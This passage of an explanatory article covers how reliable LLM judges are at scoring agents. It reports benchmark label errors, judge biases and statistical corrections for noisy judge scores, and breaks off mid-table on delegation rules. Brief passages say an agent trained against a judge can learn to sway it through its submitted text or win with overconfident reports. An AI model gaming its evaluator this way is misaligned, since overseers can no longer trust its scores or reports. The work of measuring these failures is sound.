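Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested newer judges on 931 runs by phone agents, of which 53% had succeeded. They combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs before they discussed their disagreements, so the best judges were close to the level at which people agree with one another. (The two figures aren't quite the same thing, because the judges had to match the labels people settled on after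 discussion.)

The best judge was also one of the simplest. It received the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots. More elaborate methods beat this design with two of the five models, by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then used each judge to rank 24 "agents" (four models on each of six benchmarks) by success rate. For the best judge, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Less accurate judges moved some agents by as many as 13 places. A judge can get much of this ranking right if its scores merely reflect which benchmarks are easier, so a high correlation doesn't show that it can separate two good agents on the same tasks. The human ranking is also uncertain, because there were only about 39 runs per agent on average.

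Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful and on failed runs, best predicted how closely the judge's success rates matched the human ones. The share of accepted runs that had succeeded did not predict agreement with humans on either the rates or the ranking. This makes sense because a very strict judge can score well on that measure by accepting only the most obvious successes.

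### Strict and lenient judges

The same study looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong when using the same model. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, and in 30 of them the judges rejected a success. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78, and in 71 of them the judges accepted a failure. Only 22 runs were common to both models.

The strict judges often relied too much on the last screenshot, so they missed the evidence if an agent had finished the task and then moved to another screen. They also missed changes that weren't visible on the screen. The lenient judges tended to overlook a condition in the request, such as a demand for the *nearest* parking lot, or to accept a partly finished task. Both kinds sometimes passed a run because the screen looked right, without checking the answer on it.

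More screenshots can help with the first problem, but only if the judge can read them. GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 sharper screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 very small ones, at about the same cost.

Judging each screenshot separately can also make scores too lenient. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 133 tasks in simulated iPhone apps and compared two ways of judging each criterion. One judge read the whole run. The other looked at each screenshot separately and passed a criterion if any screenshot appeared to satisfy it, which gave every criterion up to 50 chances to pass by mistake. This second judge wrongly passed 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole run.

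### Which criteria cause disagreement

The whole-run judge, which used GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed with human annotators about overall success on 89% of 128 runs by Opus 4.6 (kappa 0.77). Jang and colleagues also compared verdicts on about 1,100 individual criteria.

| What the criterion is about | Criteria | Judge disagreed with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping, selecting or clicking | 27 | 0% |
| Scrolling or swiping | 2 | 0% |
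| Entering text | 19 | 10.5% |
| Opening an app | 270 | 11.5% |
| Sending, submitting or confirming | 127 | 11.8% |
| Searching or filtering | 23 | 13.0% |
| Identifying or verifying | 158 | 13.9% |
| Reporting or answering | 166 | 15.1% |
| Other questions of meaning | 289 | 15.6% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the judge is "perfectly reliable" on simple actions and least reliable on questions of meaning, such as whether a summary is correct. The lower reliability on meaning is plausible, since people also have more room to disagree about a summary than about a tap. The claim of perfect reliability is based on 29 criteria about taps and swipes. But the judge disagreed with people on 11.5% of the criteria about opening an app, which is just as visible as tapping a button. If its real error rate on taps and swipes were also 11.5%, it would still get all 29 right about 3% of the time.

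The judge and the annotators agreed on 86% of single criteria, with a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.77 for overall success. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to agents satisfying 67% of the criteria, which raises the agreement expected by chance. But with the same chance agreement as for overall success (about 0.52), kappa would rise only to 0.72, so most of the drop comes from the judge and the annotators disagreeing more often.

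Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people most closely, with a kappa of 0.79. The larger GPT-5.4 had a kappa of only 0.51, because it rejected 27 runs that people had accepted and wrongly accepted just one.

### The same answers with a different judge

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can change when the judge changes. Three models judged the same set of answers to financial tasks, all by GPT-5.2.

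| Judge | Knowledge retrieval | Analytical reasoning | Options trading | Crypto trading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 47.4 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 47.4 | 55.2 |
| Range | 28.8 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

Scores for identical answers varied between judges by almost 29 points on knowledge retrieval and by 11.3 points overall. By comparison, the top three of the 12 agents in the benchmark's main ranking were only 2.4 points apart. Yuan and colleagues had no human scores for these answers, so the table can't show which judge was right.

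The crypto trading score hardly moved because a formula calculates it from the returns and risks of simulated trades. But a repeatable formula can still measure the wrong thing. Seven of the 12 agents got almost the same score, between 32 and 34, whether the market data was clean or manipulated. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these agents hardly traded, so their steady scores may reflect inaction rather than resistance to manipulation.

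### When the test or the label is wrong

Sometimes a judge disagrees with a reference label because the label is wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the checking program had rejected the result. In the other seven the task was broken.

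Automated scores can differ from human judgement because a benchmark's task or checker is faulty. One OSWorld task asked about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker failed it. If a judge accepts that list, comparing its verdict with WebArena's label will count the correct verdict as an error.

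The rate of wrong verdicts ranged from 0 of 24 in WorkArena to about 22% in WebArena and AssistantBench. These figures are rough because each benchmark had at most 57 runs. Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so they did not measure how often the same checkers pass bad work.

The labels used to assess the checkers are uncertain too. Two models judged all 150 runs, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed. On these difficult cases, agreement between the human groups had a kappa of 0.59. The share of the checkers' verdicts labeled wrong among the 104 ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on which model or human group did the labeling. Without screenshots, one model changed 12 of its judgments and the other 13, and both found far fewer mistakes by the checkers.

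Coding benchmarks have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model passes a problem if its change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

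These percentages apply to a deliberately difficult subset, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest of the benchmark. They amount to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

An unfair test can also reward a model for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an unmentioned parameter called `edit_only`. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, and a better programmer without that memory would have failed.

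OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers who looked at the same flagged tasks found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Tests can therefore make an agent's score too high as well as too low, and reviewers who use models may be less likely to notice when it is too high.

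### Order and length

Even with correct labels and complete evidence, a judge can be influenced by features unrelated to quality, such as the order in which it sees two results it is comparing. To measure the effect of order, a program shows the judge each pair in both orders and checks whether the verdict changes.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, did this with pairs in which the right choice was known. A program took a good answer and damaged a copy, for instance by removing sentences or changing numbers. The judge then had to choose between the original and the copy. Order bias is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the original when it comes first, minus the share when it comes second:

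$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = P(\text{prefers original} \mid \text{original first}) - P(\text{prefers original} \mid \text{original second})$$

A position bias score near zero can be misleading, because a judge may favor the first position in some pairs and the second in others. Order consistency, the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, can reveal this. KC tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, on 100 pairs in each of four languages.

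| Language | Accuracy | Order bias | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | +0.07 | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | +0.09 | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | −0.04 | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | −0.08 | 48% |

In English, the order bias was only 7 points, yet the judge changed its choice in 37% of pairs when the order was swapped. It made 37 errors in 200 judgements, one in each of those pairs, which implies that it never chose the damaged answer in both orders. If a lead had counted a preference only when it held in both orders, the lead would have made no mistakes in English but left 37 pairs undecided. In Swahili, the same rule would have left 52 pairs undecided and 8 wrong. The 100 pairs in each language come from ten original answers, so these numbers illustrate the method better than they describe judges in general.

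To measure length bias, KC made the damaged copy longer by repeating some of its sentences. The judge preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 judgements in English (7.5%) and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). Repeating sentences is a crude form of padding. A worker's report is more likely to be long because it contains extra detail, some of it useful, and a fair test would compare reports with the same content at different lengths.

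A lead that scores one result at a time avoids the problem of order between results, but length can still affect the score.

### Do judges favor their own work?

A judge may also prefer text written by its own model, which would matter if the shop used one model as both worker and judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports the gap between the scores ten recent models gave their own answers and the scores they gave other models' answers. Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher on average, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower.

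But a model's answers may actually be better or worse than the others. In the same study, the apparent self-preference disappeared once the comparison controlled for other differences. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a trusted reference score from the judge's score for the same answer. Suppose a judge gives its own model's support notes an average of 8 and another model's notes 7, while people give them 7.5 and 7. Half of the judge's one-point gap reflects a real difference in quality, and the other half may be bias.

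It could also be general leniency, so a careful test checks whether the judge is equally generous to others. In this example, it overrates its own notes by 0.5 and the others by 0:

$$\text{self-preference} = (8 - 7.5) - (7 - 7) = 0.5$$

Even studies with better controls disagree about whether judges favor models from their own families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to do so, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both the human scores and the average effect among judges from other families, and found no measurable favoritism in any of three model families.

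*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked the same answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Counting wins would have missed this bias in Qwen, which put its own answers first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges may respond to something in the text rather than to the name.

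For phone agents, Jang and colleagues found no sign that their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, favored its own model family. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash both judged the same runs by two agents from the GPT-5.4 family, and Gemini passed more of them in all four comparisons, by an average of 3 points. On the 128 runs by Opus, Gemini was the stricter judge, passing 35.2% against GPT-5.4 Mini's 39.1%. Relative to Gemini, GPT-5.4 Mini was therefore harder on agents from its own family than on Opus. One possible explanation for the lack of favoritism is that screenshots and taps carry less of a model's writing style than an essay does. This result covers only one judge and one benchmark, so a team that ranks workers from different vendors should still try a judge from outside each family.

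### Do more judges help?

A panel of judges can be much more accurate than its members if they make mistakes independently. Five independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 94% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 80% of the time. At Mohammadi's refund desk, for example, three votes from the same model brought no measurable gain.

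Different models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts the number of judges $n$ and the average correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

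With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, because the formula's result can't exceed $1/\rho$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families provided only about 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when the judges came from different companies. Correlated errors also make differences between agents look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if the analysis ignored the correlation.

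A panel can still be worth using if its members tend to make different errors. In the phone study, GPT-5-mini tended to reject good runs and Qwen tended to accept bad ones, so the runs they disagree on are probably good ones for a person to check. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a panel, and it would still miss many of the runs that both models misjudged. Hossain and colleagues recommend first using trusted examples to choose the voting method, because the best method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a few do.

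### Choosing or training agents by their scores

A judge's accuracy can look acceptable until someone uses its scores to choose between agents. Suppose the shop's developers try many versions of a worker's instructions and keep the one with the highest score. They will tend to pick a version that is good and that the judge also happens to overrate.

If the versions' true quality and the judge's errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$, a version that scores $d$ points above average can be expected to be better by only

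$$d \times \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If the true success rates vary by 3 points and the errors by 4, a version that scores 10 points above average is probably only 3.6 points better than average. Testing the winner on new tasks removes the part of its lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from a consistent bias. If a version won by writing confident reports, which the judge overrates, it will win on the new tasks too. Only a check that doesn't share the judge's bias, such as human review of some of the winner's runs, can reveal this.

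Training creates stronger pressure, because an agent adjusts its behavior thousands of times toward whatever earns a reward. Wang and colleagues trained the same small phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. They used AndroidWorld's own checking program to measure the best success rate each version reached.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
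|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's checking program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| Judge with GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| Judge with GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Judge with Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The agents trained with more accurate rewards did better, and small differences in accuracy went with large differences in success. But the agent in the first row had an unfair advantage. The program that rewarded it during training also graded the final test, so it may have learned to satisfy the program's quirks as well as to do the tasks. Comparing the agents trained with the three judges is fairer, but provides only three data points.

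GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different mistakes. When GPT-5.2 accepted a run, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. Wrongly accepting a run may harm training more than wrongly rejecting one, because it rewards the agent for failing rather than just withholding a reward it had earned. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead when the two agents were compared at their best points, but they tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

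An agent trained to raise a judge's score can also learn to sway the judge through the text it submits. A rising score during training is therefore weak evidence of better work unless the work also improves in people's judgement or on a test not used in training.

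## What can be inferred from an imperfect judge's scores?

A judge's scores can still be useful when the team knows how often the judge is wrong. A lead with one flagged delegation needs to know how likely it is that the work is faulty. That probability depends on what share of all the work is faulty, which the shop's developers want to estimate from thousands of verdicts.

### How likely a flagged delegation is to be faulty

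Take the reply-only judge from Mohammadi's refund desk, which had a recall of 0.613 and a false-alarm rate of 0.33. Suppose that 50 of the shop's last 1,000 delegations were faulty. With these rates, the judge would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty runs and about 313 of the 950 sound ones. Only 31 of its 344 flags would be right, a precision of about 0.09. (Mohammadi gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.12.)

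The same calculation in odds shows how much a single flag is worth. If a share $\pi$ of all runs is faulty, and the judge has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

Before the verdict, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19. $r/f$ is about 1.9, so a flag less than doubles those odds. For a flag to be right more often than not, $r/f$ has to be above 19, so even a judge that catches every fault can flag at most about 5% of sound runs. A pass from the reply-only judge is also weak evidence, since about 3% of the runs it passes are faulty, compared with 5% of all runs.

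Mohammadi's step-checking judge looks far better, with a recall of 0.857 and no false alarms in 100 clean runs. But a judge with a true false-alarm rate of $f$ gets through 100 clean runs without a false alarm with probability $(1-f)^{100}$. A 95% interval extends to the rate at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-f)^{100} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.025^{1/100} \approx 0.036$$

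The judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, the top of the interval. If 5% of runs are faulty, the judge's precision would be 0.55 at that rate, compared with 1.00 if it never raised a false alarm. To be confident of a precision of about 0.90, the shop would need to see no false alarms in about 736 clean runs.

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter this much because clean runs are so common. Mohammadi's panel of three votes raised one false alarm in 100 clean runs when a majority was needed to flag a run, and two when a single vote was enough. If 5% of runs are faulty, that extra false alarm lowers precision from 0.82 to 0.70, even though the single-vote rule catches more faults.

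### Correcting the fault rate

The developers can't use the raw flag rate as an estimate of the fault rate. The reply-only judge flags 34.4% of runs when only 5% are faulty. But the flag rate $p$ consists of correct flags and false alarms:

$$p = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

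$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.344 - 0.33}{0.613 - 0.33} \approx 0.05$$

This recovers the right answer, but only because the example uses the exact false-alarm rate. If the developers believed the rate was 0.31, they would get an estimate of about 11%, and at 0.35 they would get −2%, which is impossible. Each point of error in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate by more than three points, because the correction divides by $r - f$ (known as Youden's $J$), which is only 0.283.

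Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model judges and give an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They estimate success rates, but the formula for fault rates is equivalent:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\pi^2\, r(1-r)}{m_F} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_S}\right]$$

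The first term comes from the $N$ runs that only the judge has scored. The other two come from the runs used to measure the judge, $m_F$ of them faulty and $m_S$ sound. Suppose the reply-only judge scores 10,000 of the shop's delegations, and its error rates come from 300 faulty and 100 sound runs, as at the refund desk. The estimate is then 5% plus or minus 31 points. Almost 99% of the variance comes from the 100 sound runs, so having the judge score a million delegations would barely narrow that margin.

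When faults are rare, most of the labels should therefore go to sound runs. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten runs of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. For the reply-only judge, the best division of 200 labels would be roughly 190 sound runs and 10 faulty ones. The developers don't know which runs are sound until someone has checked them, but a random sample will contain mostly sound runs.

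### Combining human labels with judge scores

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average error without using its recall or false-alarm rate. People check a random sample of the runs, and the developers subtract the judge's flag rate on that sample from the fault rate people found. They then add the difference to the judge's flag rate on all the other runs.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 delegations and a better judge. People check 400 of the delegations at random and find 20 faulty, or 5.0%. The judge flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 380 sound ones, or 6.0% of the sample, which is one percentage point higher than the rate people found. It flags 566 of the other 9,600 delegations, or 5.9%. Subtracting the one-point difference gives an estimated fault rate of 4.9%.

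Both samples contribute to the uncertainty. If $D$ is the human label minus the judge's label on one run (1 for a missed fault, −1 for a false alarm and 0 if they agree), $n$ is the number of runs people checked, and $N$ is the number of other runs, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{n}$$

In the shop, the first term is about 0.000006 and the second about 0.000075, so again most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample.

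This method can do harm if the judge is poor. With the reply-only judge, the variance would be about five times as high as if the developers had ignored the judge and used only the human labels. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{z}_N - \bar{z}_n)$$

$\bar{y}_n$ is the human fault rate on the sample, and $\bar{z}_n$ and $\bar{z}_N$ are the judge's flag rates on the sample and on the other runs. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the method above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.63 for the better judge and 0.06 for the reply-only judge. The table compares the methods for the better judge, and its last column shows how many human labels would give the same margin without a judge.

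| Method | Estimated fault rate | 95% margin | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags only | 5.9% | ±0.5 points | none |
| 400 human labels only | 5.0% | ±2.1 points | 400 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 4.9% | ±2.2 points | about 390 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.9% | ±1.8 points | about 590 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 4.9% | ±1.5 points | about 790 |

The raw flag rate has the smallest margin of error, but it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals of this kind almost never contained the true value. The Rogan-Gladen correction removes the bias, but here its estimate is slightly less precise than one based on the 400 labels alone.

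This agrees with a general result in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When the labeled runs are a random subset of all the runs, prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The paper also shows that, for pass-or-fail labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is as precise in large samples as any such method can be.

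### How much labeling can a judge save?

Without a judge, the number of random labels needed for a margin of $h$ is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\pi(1-\pi)}{h^2}$$

At a 5% fault rate, this comes to 456 labels for a margin of 2 points and about 1,825 for a margin of 1 point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far a judge can reduce these numbers, even if it scores an unlimited number of runs for free. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, the judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

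$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The reply-only judge's scores would multiply the effective number of labels by 1.02, making 400 labels as informative as about 407. For the step-checking judge, the factor is about 6.7 if it never raises false alarms, but only 1.8 if it wrongly flags 3.6% of sound runs. The refund desk results are compatible with either false-alarm rate.

The main result is that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people on at least half of the runs, but no more often than the worker succeeds. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, so the shop would still need at least 228 labels for a margin of 2 points.

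Suppose a worker fails on 5 of 100 runs and the judge is wrong on 5. If the judge catches every fault, its mistakes are all false alarms, so half of its ten flags are wrong and $\tau_{\max}$ is about 1.9. If its mistakes are all missed faults, it never flags anything and saves no labels. In both cases, the judge agrees with people on 95% of runs, so the agreement rate doesn't show how much labeling a judge saves.

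Dorner and colleagues tested older models on MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. With pass-or-fail scores, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two even when the judge was stronger than the model it assessed.

The theorem assumes that the human labels are correct, that people check a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also treats the labels as a black box and doesn't model how difficult each task is. Dorner and colleagues tried dividing the tasks into groups and sampling from each, but at the frontier, adding a judge to this method rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

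A more promising way around the limit is to choose work that is easier to check than to do. If the judge makes only $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the worker, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. The better judge in the table is wrong on 3% of runs and the workers fail on 5%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and the limit is about 3.3, though the judge's actual $\tau_{\max}$ is about 2. Delegated work often suits this approach, because running a test or opening a saved file can take much less skill than writing the code.

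The Rogan-Gladen correction needs an even better judge to help. Lee and colleagues compared it with using all the labels for a direct estimate, again assuming unlimited free judge scores. A judge that is equally accurate on sound and faulty runs must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to help, and at 85% it helps only when about half of the runs succeed. If only 5% of runs are faulty, even a judge that is right 95% of the time doesn't help. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

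Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. But the corrected success rate in that example is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and a success rate of one third, 200 labels give an interval about 0.2 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take almost 900 labels.

### When the faults change

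Labels go out of date as the work changes. Suppose the shop's workers improve until only 2% of delegations are faulty, while the better judge keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate. The judge's flag rate falls to about 3.7%. If the developers reuse the old 400 labels, prediction-powered inference gives an estimated fault rate of 2.7%, and the tuned version gives 3.5%. The tuned version does worse because it relies more on the fault rate in the old human labels.

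The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 2.0%. Lee and colleagues recommend it because it works even if the fault rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The developers can therefore reuse old labels with this correction, but they need a fresh random sample for prediction-powered inference.

Error rates often don't stay the same, however, because a judge catches some kinds of fault more easily than others. The reply-only judge's recall of 0.613, for example, is an average of 0.451 for silent faults and 0.840 for faults that broke the outcome, so it would change with the mix. If the true recall is now $r'$, the corrected estimate will on average be

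$$\pi \times \frac{r' - f}{r - f}$$

With a true fault rate of 5%, the corrected fault rate would be 2.1% if all the faults were silent and 9.0% if all of them broke the outcome. If workers replaced all their outcome-breaking faults with the same number of silent ones, the corrected rate would fall by more than three quarters while the true rate stayed at 5%.

The false-alarm rate can change too. At the refund desk, it fell from 33% to 23% after a software update. With the new rate and 5% of runs faulty, the judge would flag at most about 27% of runs, even if it caught every fault. Anyone still using the old 33% would get a negative fault rate, which is easier to recognize as an error than a plausible estimate like 2.1%.

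*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy by building the judge's error rates into the estimate. One version of the method lets those rates differ between groups of outputs. The developers could use it to treat refunds and code repairs separately, but they would still have to notice when a new kind of fault appeared within a group. The most direct protection is to keep checking a small random sample of current work.

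### Comparing two workers

Comparing workers requires more care, because a judge may have a different error rate for each. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of each worker's runs can still overrate one worker by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without knowing more about the judge, the developers can't be sure which worker is better unless the workers' true success rates differ by more than 20 points.

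Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every worker's score can give badly wrong estimates, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

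| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the worse model higher with high confidence, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The judge's $J$ was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so a single set of error rates could not be accurate for both. PPI++ was the only method that ranked the better model higher, but it overstated the difference so much that its interval excluded the true value.

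Fiedler therefore recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing a correction. A clear difference is a strong warning against sharing, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate (Gemma led by 0.3 points), and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

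Fiedler advises stating whether the scores are corrected and how, where the labels came from, and what the intervals cover. The shop's developers could report a fault rate of 4.9% plus or minus 1.5 points, estimated with PPI++ from 400 randomly chosen delegations that people checked. They should also report that the judge caught 16 of 20 faults and falsely flagged 8 of 380 sound runs. With only 20 faults, its true recall could be between about 56% and 94%, which matters to a lead deciding whether to trust a pass. If $J$ is low, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favorable result.

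## How can scores and traces guide the next delegation?

An overall fault rate shows the shop's developers how good a worker is, but the lead has to decide which parts of the next task to hand over. A cheap worker may be good at page layouts and poor at payment code. *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) extracts these strengths and weaknesses from old traces and puts them in the lead's prompt as delegation rules, without retraining either model.

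### From old traces to delegation rules

The lead and the worker first do the same tasks alone. In one test, Arya and Jain had GLM 5.2, the lead, and MiniMax M3, the worker, each build five web applications. MiniMax M3 costs roughly a quarter as much per token as GLM 5.2.

Another model then reads the traces one at a time and labels each step by the kind of work, such as planning, verification or backend logic (the code that handles requests on the server). It adds a label when no existing one fits and merges duplicate labels at the end. It sorted the 1,055 steps in the ten traces into nine kinds of work.

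A program adds up what each model spent on each kind, and a judge scores how well each model did it. The judge sees the task, both models' steps under the names A and B, and the final test results. If $c_L$ and $c_W$ are the average costs for the lead and the worker, then

$$\text{Saving} = 1 - \frac{c_W}{c_L}, \qquad \text{Risk} = 0.5\,\bar{g} + 0.5\,g^{\max}$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the average drop in quality when the worker replaces the lead, and $g^{\max}$ is the largest drop on any one task. Both run from 0 to 1. Counting the largest drop penalizes a worker that is usually good but occasionally terrible. The developer then chooses a setting $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which gives more weight to savings as it rises:

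$$D = \delta \times \text{Saving} - (1-\delta) \times \text{Risk}$$

The rule is to delegate if $D$ is at least 0.15 and to keep the work if $D$ is −0.15 or lower. For values in between, the lead decides case by case.

For backend logic, the lead scored 7.1 out of 10 and the worker scored 5.2, but using the worker saved 77%. On the applications where both models did this kind of work, the average drop was 0.24 and the largest was 0.45. The risk is the midpoint of those two figures, 0.345.

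| $\delta$ | Weighted saving | Weighted risk | $D$ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.077 | 0.311 | −0.23 | Keep |
| 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.207 | +0.10 | Case by case |
| 0.75 | 0.578 | 0.086 | +0.49 | Delegate |

The lead does the planning and wrapping up at every setting. Work with too few scores, or very inconsistent ones, is always assigned case by case. The rules are plain text, so developers can override them. For example, the shop could keep all payment code with the lead, however much delegating it would save.

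At the highest setting, 0.75, the judge's scores hardly matter. Even at the worst possible risk, 1, $D$ would reach 0.15 for any work on which the worker is at least 54% cheaper. In both of Arya and Jain's tests, the worker was at least 60% cheaper on every kind of work, so apart from the exceptions, the rule would have been "delegate" whatever quality the judge had found.

### What the rules achieved

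Arya and Jain tested the rules three times on each of ten new applications from ViBench, where an agent tries out the finished application in a browser. They also ran 23 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 twice each, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the lead and GPT-6 Luna as the worker.

| Set-up | ViBench score | Terminal-Bench passes | ViBench cost | Terminal-Bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | 70.2 | 54.3% | $0.83 | $1.17 |
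| Lead alone, with the list of subtasks | 68.9 | 58.7% | $0.50 | $0.99 |
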